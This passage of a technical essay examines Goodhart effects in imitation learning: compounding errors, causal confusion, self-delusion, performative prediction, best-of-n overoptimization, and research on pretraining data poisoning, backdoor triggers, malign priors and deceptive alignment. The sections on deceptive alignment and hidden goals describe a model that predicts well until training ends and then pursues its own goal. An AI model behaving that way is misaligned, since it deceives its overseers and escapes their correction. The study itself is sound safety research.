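| 2.9 | 1 in a million | 0.58 |
| Approaching 3 | Approaching none | Approaching 0 |

Picking the highest U from a hundred or so options works well, but picking it from a million works much worse, because at that point the boundary determines V and the correlation hardly matters. If a demonstrator's actions follow this distribution, about one in a million has U above 2.9, and the same is true of the imitator's actions. Such actions are too rare to do much harm unless someone searches for them, which a pure imitator doesn't do.

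Training searches for parameters that give a low loss. Garrabrant counts many cases of overfitting as extremal effects, and a clone that memorizes its training record is an example. Held-out data can reveal memorization, but not what a clone will do in situations the demonstrator never reached.

### Drift into unfamiliar situations

An imitator can reach situations missing from its training data without searching for anything. Recordings of a careful driver who never leaves the lane contain no examples of steering back into it. If a model trained on those recordings makes a small steering error and crosses the line, nothing in its training determines what it does next.

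Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors of this kind can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone has a 0.1% chance of error at each step while it is in the lane, and after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. Over 100 steps, it gets 4.9 wrong on average. Over 200 steps, it gets 18.8 wrong, almost four times as many, because it has twice as many chances to leave the lane and each departure ruins more steps on average. If the clone could recover immediately from every error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

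If each step costs between 0 and 1, the general bound is

clone's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε,

where T is the number of steps and ε is the clone's error rate in the situations the demonstrator visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that extra cost really does grow this fast in some tasks. They propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The clone drives, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, and engineers add those answers to the training data and retrain. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

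If a clone has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. If the demonstrator can steer back within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

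The quadratic bound is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found that cloning with log loss can avoid it under certain conditions. They also proved that, for consistent demonstrators, consulting the demonstrator during training cannot improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions about the policies.

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the growth can be worse than quadratic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which the effect of any small push dies away by itself. Even in these systems, a clone that responds smoothly and predictably to its situation can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the paper's proof, the demonstrations don't reveal which of two systems the clone is controlling, and the corrections that steady one system destabilize the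 other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies did.

Simchowitz and colleagues find that demonstrations covering a wider range of situations can reduce the problem, and so can more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* studies chunking and broader data because changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent error from growing exponentially in the worst case.

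Drift can do as much damage as an extremal Goodhart effect, but it has a different cause. Extremal effects get worse with a stronger optimizer because it finds more overrated actions, whereas a more accurate clone usually drifts less. Random errors can easily crash a car, but they are unlikely to produce a harmful plan that needs many coordinated steps. To reduce drift, engineers need demonstrations of how to recover from errors, not a better grader, since a pure imitator doesn't use one.

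### Causal effects

Garrabrant observes that causal Goodhart effects disappear when someone samples situations where U is high instead of intervening to raise U. A pure imitator doesn't select for U, so in the wedding ring example it would restrict ring sales only as often as the people it copies do.

But an imitator in use does act, and its training data show what happened when someone else was acting. Some patterns in those data hold only while the demonstrator is in control, so likelihood can stop being a guide to good behavior once the imitator takes over. When that happens, it is a causal Goodhart effect with likelihood as the proxy.

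de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a clone that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well but drives badly, while a clone that can't see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians.

Suppose 1,000 frames of video contain five stops, and the driver brakes for 20 frames in each. The rule "brake if the brake light was on in the last frame" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it gets 10 frames wrong and is 99% accurate. On the road, a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only when the car is already braking. A rule based on pedestrians that is wrong in 2% of frames is less accurate on the recording but much safer to use.

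de Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One clone had information about where the car had recently been, and the other did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

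An engineer who chose between these clones by held-out error would pick the worse driver. Held-out data doesn't help because, like the training data, it comes from drives in which the demonstrator was in control.

de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which inputs really cause the demonstrator's actions. One way is to ask the demonstrator about the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. The other is to run the candidates and favor those that earn more reward. This works without a demonstrator, but it selects policies by a score, so any flaw in the score can cause Goodhart effects again.

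Clones can also rely too little on the past. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that modern diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, made surprisingly little use of their past actions. Its method trains them to predict past actions along with future ones, so that they learn how the two are connected.

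### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A clone that matched the driver exactly wouldn't have the brake light problem, because it would also match the first frame of every stop. Even a model that predicts the record perfectly can have another problem if the demonstrator knew something the model cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion.

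Suppose the clerk reads delivery times off a screen that the clone can't see. The clone picks a number at random and tells the customer "four days". In the transcripts, parcels always took four days when the clerk said so, so the clone is now certain that this one will too, although the real chance is 10%. If the customer asks whether to stay home on the fourth day, the clone will say yes.

Feedback doesn't always correct the mistake, as Ortega and colleagues show with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each a 20% chance.

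Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as though the expert had made it, the weight for arm 3 being best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the other four arms is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is best then rises from 20% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or about 33%, even though the pull won nothing. If the imitator uses only the result, the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%.

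| | Probability that arm 3 is best | Chance of pulling arm 3 next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After losing, with the pull treated as evidence | 33% | 27% |
| After losing, with only the result treated as evidence | 8% | 14% |

After each loss on arm 3, the deluded imitator doubles the odds in that arm's favor, relative to any other arm, when it should cut them to a third. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although arm 1 was best. It settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of three runs. An imitator that learned only from results came to favor the best arm in all three.

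The model can fix this by treating its own actions as interventions. Someone who sets a thermometer's needle by hand learns nothing about the temperature from where it points. But the model then needs to represent how the hidden fact affected the demonstrator's choices, and transcripts usually omit that fact.

Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done instead. The model's log loss depends on the probability it gave that answer. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as a clone gets more accurate. A larger model or dataset doesn't remove the bias from hidden facts.

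Recordings alone can't generally replace the demonstrator. If the model says "four days" where the clerk said "six", the recording doesn't show what the clerk would have done next. A different recording that begins with "four days" doesn't help, because the clerk's screen showed something else in that conversation. The problem becomes negligible when the visible information reveals the hidden fact, such as when the customer pastes in the tracking page.

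### Newer work on hidden information

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) identifies conditions under which recordings are enough to remove part of the bias. It distinguishes information that only the demonstrator had from noise that nobody saw. For example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasonal demand, but recorded ticket prices also include unpredictable changes in operating costs. A clone that predicts prices from recent prices learns these cost changes as if they were part of the staff's policy.

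The method works out how the staff respond to their situation using only history from before the current noise began. It requires the noise to be added to the action and to fade within a known number of steps. The clone still can't know everything the staff knew about demand, so it has to infer what it can from past behavior.

The same problem occurs when one language model learns from another. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, discusses training in which the teacher has information that the student lacks. In one experiment, models that reason before answering performed up to 17% worse after this training. Drawing on robotics, the review concludes that the extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorize it.

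In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) studies an idealized imitator that never treats its own actions as evidence. The paper proves that even if the imitator runs forever, its expected total KL divergence from what the demonstrator would have written in its place is finite, so it makes only finitely many large deviations. The proof assumes that a coin flip decides who writes each action and that the imitator can't predict the flip. If it can, it may predict the demonstrator well and still act differently on its own turns. No computer could run this imitator exactly, and Ortega says the result is not a safety guarantee.

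A language model's own output can strongly affect what it does next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum and inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the models made later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

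In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, number ledger entries without reasoning first, then added 10 to one of its recorded numbers. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20. In a careful bookkeeper's records, the last number is a reliable guide to the next, but the model's own record is reliable only if the model has kept count.

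Letting past errors affect later predictions can be correct. Suppose a company's transcripts come from many clerks, of whom 95% are careful and get 0.1% of answers wrong, while 5% are careless and get 20% wrong. After one wrong answer, there is a 91% chance that the clerk is careless, so the chance that the next answer is wrong rises to 18%. A perfect clone that makes this inference from its own answers produces clusters of errors, as the clerks do, and has the same overall error rate of 1.1%.

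If the clone also makes errors that no clerk would have made, each one can lead it to continue as a careless clerk would. A small flaw in prediction can therefore cause many more errors over a long conversation. This drift can increase the rate of human-like errors even though nothing selects for them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Log loss rewards honest forecasts only if a forecast cannot affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability q that a bank will fail, and a higher q makes more customers withdraw their money, so that the true probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6q. The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is 50%, which has an expected log loss of 0.693. A forecast of 83% raises the true probability to 70%, so it is wrong by 13 percentage points, yet its expected loss is lower, at 0.665. The forecaster does better by making failure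 more likely, because an outcome is easier to predict when it is more certain. A forecast of 17% has the same expected loss, because it raises the bank's probability of survival to 70%.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers forecasts that stay accurate after publication. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a score can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to one that stays accurate. The paper proves that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

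Ordinary behavior cloning avoids the problem because the transcripts exist before training, so the clone's predictions can't change them. The problem could arise if the clone drafted replies for clerks to edit and the company scored it on how well its drafts predicted the replies the clerks sent. Busy clerks might send a draft unchanged even when they would have written something better themselves.

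The outcome then depends on how the company uses the score. If it retrains the clone on each batch of replies as fixed data, the training doesn't reward the clone for influencing the clerks. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 90% and keeps moving to the latest observed failure rate goes to 74%, then 64%, and eventually to the honest 50%. If the company instead tries many versions of the clone and keeps the one with the lowest loss on replies sent, it selects for drafts that clerks will accept without changes.

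## Adversarial effects: manipulated data and hidden goals in the model

An adversarial Goodhart effect needs a second agent with its own goal. A pure imitator ignores the support company's grader, so nobody can steer it by fooling the grader. But its training optimizes its fit to recorded text, and an adversary could exploit that. People outside can write text for the model to copy. Training might also produce a part of the model that has its own goal and predicts well only as long as doing so serves that goal.

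### Text written to be copied

Developers take most pretraining text from the public web, where strangers can add to it. Planting text there to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much planted text it takes to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contains a certain phrase (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

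Planted text can also shift a model's preferences. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text favoring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.001% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favored company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean text. Fine-tuning both models on clean demonstrations reduced the gap from 11 points to about 2. This fine-tuning is also imitation, so an imitator can lose much of a planted preference by copying clean examples.

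The effect lasted longer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted text in 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. In the most successful version, the largest model took a harmful action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. The figure had been 92.0% before the last two stages of clean training, so those stages did not remove the behavior. Some effect remained even when they planted text in 0.0005% of the data.

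Larger models kept more of the planted behavior in this experiment, but in the one by Graf and colleagues they kept less of it after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a response to an unusual trigger rarely comes up in clean training, so there is little chance to correct it, while a general preference affects ordinary answers, where training can correct it.

Text can have similar effects even when nobody intends harm. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behavior. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

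### Why log loss is no defense

Log loss is lowest when a model matches the record, whether the record is genuine or forged. Suppose a fraudster slips 20 forged conversations into a record of a million. In each one, the customer mentions a code that no real customer uses, and the clerk grants a refund without checking anything. The forgeries are only 0.002% of the record, but no other conversations contain the code. A clone that fits the record perfectly will therefore grant a refund whenever a customer mentions the code, and the fraudster can use it as often as they like. The clone's loss on genuine conversations rises by at most 0.00002 nats per conversation, too little for engineers to notice.

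The fraudster would do worse with a phrase that real customers also use. If the phrase appears in 180 genuine conversations where the clerk checked first, the forgeries are only 10% of the total, so a perfect clone skips the check 10% of the time. Manipulation is therefore harder on subjects that many people write about. Graf and colleagues warn that manipulation may be easier in languages with little text online.

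The example also suggests why the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A refund is the best prediction after the code whether the record holds a million conversations or a billion, so the clone only needs enough forged examples to learn the pattern.

Training with log loss strongly pushes a clone to learn the forged reply. A clone that gives this reply a probability of 0.001% incurs a loss of 11.5 nats each time it appears. Log loss penalizes the clone as heavily for ignoring forged habits as for ignoring the clerk's own rare ones.

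Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how altered text affects a model's overall quality. If ε is the altered share, the training loss is

(1 − ε) × loss on clean text + ε × loss on altered text.

They prove that, if the loss varies smoothly enough, the damage to performance on clean text is proportional to ε² when ε is small, so altering a tenth as much text does a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, the damage followed a different power of ε, which changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Both results concern average quality, and a model can do well on average while containing a planted response.

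The worst-case guarantee for exact imitation doesn't help against manipulated data, because Jessica Taylor's adversary could choose where the proxy was wrong but could not alter the actions being copied. Any defense has to come from the choice of data. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter text by its origin and treat what visitors add to a web page differently from the page's own content.

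### Copying a planner

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a model could become dangerous because it imitates people well. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible model that favors simple explanations should learn to predict those decisions by planning too, but it probably won't learn exactly the same process. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. A model that plans with the wrong goal or planning horizon might then seek power or resources to achieve its goal.

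Suppose the clerk tries to leave each customer satisfied at the end of the conversation. One model predicts the clerk's answers by planning for a satisfied customer at the end of the conversation, and another does so by planning for satisfied customers over the next ten years. If nothing the clerk says to one customer affects any other, both models choose the same answers and have the same loss. They may behave very differently if the company later lets them edit its satisfaction survey.

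The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in people's goals is a problem here if the model acts on one interpretation in situations the record doesn't cover. Krueger is unsure how serious this risk is, and grants that the copy's errors may be small enough to be harmless, or that developers could choose models that can't plan.

Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of this argument, which says that a model may learn "achieve X" because it is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and that the best way to achieve almost anything is to take control of humanity first. They reply that a predictor must fit all its data. No human has ever planned that way, and even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from such planning. Perhaps people act optimally in a few special contexts, but a model that predicted optimal planning there and human planning everywhere else would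 be a "curiously cumbersome" account of the data. Cohen and Hutter have also argued that an imitator that caused human extinction would be a very poor imitation.

This reply is strong when the two kinds of planning lead to different choices in the record. Suppose in one of every 100 decisions, the optimal planner gives the person's actual choice half the probability that the human planner gives it. If the optimal planner is 50 bits simpler, it starts with an advantage of 2^50 to 1. That advantage is gone after about 5,000 decisions, and after 10,000 the odds are 2^50 to 1 in favor of the human planner.

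But if the planners would make the same choice in every recorded case, as the clerk's one-conversation and ten-year planners would, no amount of data will distinguish them. The reply therefore works against a planner that would have chosen differently from the demonstrators given the same options, but not against one that differs only when it has options they lacked.

The argument also has an empirical premise, that networks tend to learn one general account of human behavior instead of a patchwork of separate ones. The poisoning experiments show that networks can readily learn a patchwork, since the models imitated ordinary text almost everywhere and did something quite different after a trigger. But the planted text taught them that exception, whereas ordinary human text contains no examples of people planning without human limits.

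A network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, which would make it a dangerous planner for part of its training. A pure imitator takes no actions during training, so this would matter mainly if engineers stopped training too early.

### Hostile hypotheses in a universal predictor

A universal predictor, also known as Solomonoff induction, forecasts by considering every computer program that could be generating its data. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and discards programs whose output doesn't match the data so far. The starting weights are called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. No computer can run such a predictor, but theorists use it as a model of ideal prediction.

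Christiano argued in 2016 that hostile beings might control the forecasts of Solomonoff induction. Suppose it has to predict a camera's readings. The straightforward program describes our laws of physics and then picks out that camera from everything else in our universe, which takes many bits. A rival program describes another simple universe where intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants might realize that predictors elsewhere could be running their universe as a hypothesis. They could then produce the correct camera readings for years, followed by a false one just when somebody was relying on the forecast. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) summarizes the idea by saying that many programs will contain agents with preferences, and that those agents will try to influence the prior and succeed.

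Garrabrant counts this as an adversarial Goodhart effect. The goal is a program that will always predict well, and the proxy is how well it has predicted so far.

The argument depends on which program is shorter. If the hostile program were 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have 1,024 times the weight, and past data couldn't change this because both programs fit that data perfectly. Cohen and Hutter think the hostile program is longer. The beings it simulates can't see our world, so they have to pick the data they imitate at random from some range of important worlds. A program could draw from the same range directly, without simulating any beings, and this should take fewer bits. Cohen and Hutter add that if the hostile explanation were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own observations too.

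Wyeth once held a similar view but, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), finds the argument harder to dismiss. A universal predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. We take it for granted that our observations come from a planet with intelligent life, but the predictor has to use bits to specify this. The hostile program may need almost no extra bits for it, because beings that evolved in a simple universe would choose to imitate places where somebody makes decisions. The argument depends on whether "a place where important decisions happen" takes fewer bits to describe directly or to obtain by letting life evolve, and Wyeth doesn't find the answer clear.

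The hostile program still has to meet many conditions. Its universe must be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have room for enormous computations, and its inhabitants must care about influencing worlds they will never see. It is also unclear how they could know which of their actions affect the program's output, although they might get around this by writing the same message in a great many places. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't run it or simulate anyone who does. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't hostile in practice.

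Log loss limits how often such a predictor can be wrong. If the true explanation is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's total excess loss over all its predictions is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats. A commenter on Wyeth's post cited this kind of bound as a reason for trust. Another replied that a hostile hypothesis can predict correctly for any length of time before making its false prediction. The bound doesn't rule this out. A predictor that gives a probability of only 0.1% to what happens loses 6.9 nats, so the bound allows about 100 such mistakes, and a single one could be enough to cause harm.

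Real imitators are neural networks, which do far too little computation to simulate a universe. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself thinks only that the argument may be correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build. For those systems, the more relevant worry is that an agent could arise within the network.

### Deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this worry in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitators because they read the original examples as about reinforcement learning. Suppose training produces a network containing an agent with its own goal. The agent believes it is part of a model in training, that training will change it if the model predicts badly, and that the model's outputs will later affect the world. It therefore makes the model predict human behavior accurately until training ends, and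 then pursues its goal. This model can have the same loss on the training data as an honest imitator. According to Cohen and Hutter, the 2019 paper argues only that deceptive alignment might happen.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that the agent has no reason to form those beliefs. It exists only because it helps the network predict, so it needs to know only how its choices affect the network's computation. It has never seen one of its choices change anything outside that computation. A model of the world in which its choices affect only the computation explains everything it has observed. Adding a link from those choices to a computer on Earth, and from there to the future, makes the model more complicated. They accept that the agent may know a great deal about Earth, but they doubt that it would see its own choices as having effects there.

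This accurately describes how a pure imitator is trained, because the text is fixed in advance. It doesn't apply when a model learns from the results of its own actions, as in reinforcement learning or when a system keeps learning while in use.

Even a pure imitator is trained on many descriptions of how people train and use language models. Whether a network applies those descriptions to itself is an empirical question. Tice and colleagues found that writing about AI changes how models behave, but it may only change the kind of AI character the model portrays, which would not require an agent that knows it is in training.

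Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the agent. To get a low loss, the deceptive model must contain a part that predicts what a human would do. The agent's only useful job during training is to approve that prediction every time, and as Cohen and Hutter put it, "a rock could do that." Each update should therefore tend to replace the agent with automatic approval or use its parameters to improve the predictions.

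They expect the agent to fade even if it shares parameters with the part that imitates. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings. If engineers stop training it on audio, it will gradually lose the ability to identify artists as its parameters specialize in pictures. They are less confident in this reply than in their others because it depends on how developers design the network.

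The poisoning studies give indirect evidence of how fast an unused ability fades. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a planted response, while the one Hu and colleagues planted survived almost intact. The gradient of the loss changes a parameter only if the change would affect predictions on the training data, so a part of the model that stays inactive until an unusual cue appears may last a long time. An agent that examines every input is more likely to be trained away, because it uses computation that could otherwise improve predictions. But these experiments planted fixed responses, not agents with goals, so they can't show how long such an agent would last.

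### The other three arguments

Cohen and Hutter also answer three shorter arguments.

- Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a good predictor must decide what to think about, and that the part making those decisions might seize control of humanity in order to predict better. They reply, as they do to deceptive alignment, that this part has no reason to connect its choices with the outside world.
- The writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a model might take its own recent output for the start of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story to its catastrophic end. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would not produce a plan that works.
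- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability, which might discover that controlling people is useful. They reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A model might compute which emails would get a factory built, but nothing happens unless something sends them.

The reply to Branwen assumes that the model writes no better than a human author. A perfect imitator would write no better, even if predicting people takes more ability than people have, but a model that extrapolates beyond its data might. The last reply assumes that the model uses the plan only to predict what a person would do. If developers connect the model to an email account, a faithful imitator will send the emails that the person would have sent, including any that are part of the person's own plans.

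### Looking for hidden goals in trained models

Developers also discuss hidden goals when describing their own systems. Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On the opposing view, which Anthropic pictures as a monster in a mask, the model has aims beyond producing plausible text and plays the Assistant only to further them. Anthropic is confident that its account explains an important part of how AI assistants behave, but is less sure that it is complete, and asks whether later training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

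That uncertainty concerns what happens after pretraining, so it is a weaker reason to suspect a pure imitator. A hidden goal would still be hard to rule out by ordinary testing. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and an agent waiting for the right moment could look just as normal.

Cohen and Hutter dispute that training would find and keep a deceptive model, though they do not deny that such a model could fit the training data as well as an honest one. Comparing log loss can't settle the dispute, because both models would score the same. The answer depends on which model is easier for a network to learn and how quickly training erodes the parts the network doesn't need. Researchers would have to measure both in models trained only to predict.

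## Choosing the best of several samples

A pure imitator samples one answer and uses it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same question, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top-ranked one. The model and its log loss don't change, but the whole system now selects for a proxy. A user who keeps pressing "regenerate" until an answer looks good does much the same thing, with their own impression as the scorer.

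People use best-of-n because it works. OpenAI reported in a 2022 post that choosing the best of four answers noticeably improved human ratings of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning.

### How far selection can move a model

Suppose a model produces a certain output with probability p. Best-of-n can return that output only if it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability at most np. So however bad the scorer is, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, and it never returns an output the model would never produce.

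Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output when no two outputs have the same score. It is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For a rare output at the very top of the ranking, this is close to np, where p is the output's probability in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore makes such an output nearly n times as likely, which is the maximum possible increase.

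The KL divergence from the original model also has a simple formula. Give each output a percentile u, from 0 to 1, according to its score. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the winners. The average of ln u for the winners is −1/n, so

KL(best-of-n ‖ model) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

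| n | Largest possible factor | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that the same output never comes up twice. Otherwise it is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues point out that many earlier papers treated it as always exact, and they give a counterexample. If a model has two possible outputs, each with a probability of 50%, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. They also prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. The error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats if no output has a probability above one in a million, which is usually true of long outputs but often not of one-word outputs.

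### The clerk's answers

Suppose the support company applies best-of-n to a perfect clone of its clerk. As in the quantilizer example, the grader gives 10 points to a fabrication, 8 to a candid answer and 2 to a vague one. Its scores are accurate except for fabrications, which are really worth −20. The system therefore returns a fabrication whenever the n drafts include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

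| n | Fabrications | Average grader's score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7.48 | 7.18 |
| 2 | 2% | 7.99 | 7.39 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 8.30 | 3.84 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.27 | −9.75 |

The clone still writes fabrications 1% of the time. They reach customers more often only because the grader prefers them.

The best choice here is n = 2. A second draft cuts vague answers from 9% to under 1% and adds only one percentage point of fabrications. After that, there are hardly any vague answers left to remove, and by n = 3 the system is slightly worse than the clone alone. If a fabrication were really worth 5 points, best-of-n would beat the clone for every n from 2 to 20. As with a quantilizer, the right choice depends on how bad the scorer's errors are.

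A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which samples from the top tenth of the clerk's answers, fabricates 10% of the time. Best-of-10 fabricates 9.6% of the time. Both methods can make an answer at most 10 times as likely as it was from the clerk. Jessica Taylor's worst-case guarantee for quantilizers also applies to best-of-n. The grader overrates the clerk's answers by 0.3 points on average, so it can overrate the winners of best-of-16 by at most 16 × 0.3, or 4.8 points, on average. The actual figure is 4.46.

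### OpenAI's curves from 2022

The same rise and fall appears with real language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for vast numbers of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then selected answers with a small reward model and scored the selected answers with the large one. As n grew, the score from the large model rose and then fell.

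For best-of-n, the gain over the unselected model closely followed

gain = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d², selection stops being worthwhile altogether at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If quality peaked at n = 16, for example, the gain would disappear at about 7.3 nats, or n ≈ 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the later part of the curve was a real prediction.

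Larger reward models and more training comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Using a larger model to write the answers did not make overoptimization worse.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gain as best-of-n. OpenAI's post reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. Best-of-n improves quality more per nat but also starts to reduce it after fewer nats, so this doesn't mean it is safe up to n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods.

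They also note that ordinary regressional effects can't explain the fall. If the small model's error were independent bell-curve noise, the large model's score would keep rising with the small one's, only more slowly.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) updates this work with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. Extra selection therefore stops helping once K passes a level set by log M. To double that level, developers would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

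### When quality turns down

Buyers at auctions face a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n, where a larger n makes it more likely that the scorer overrates the winning answer.

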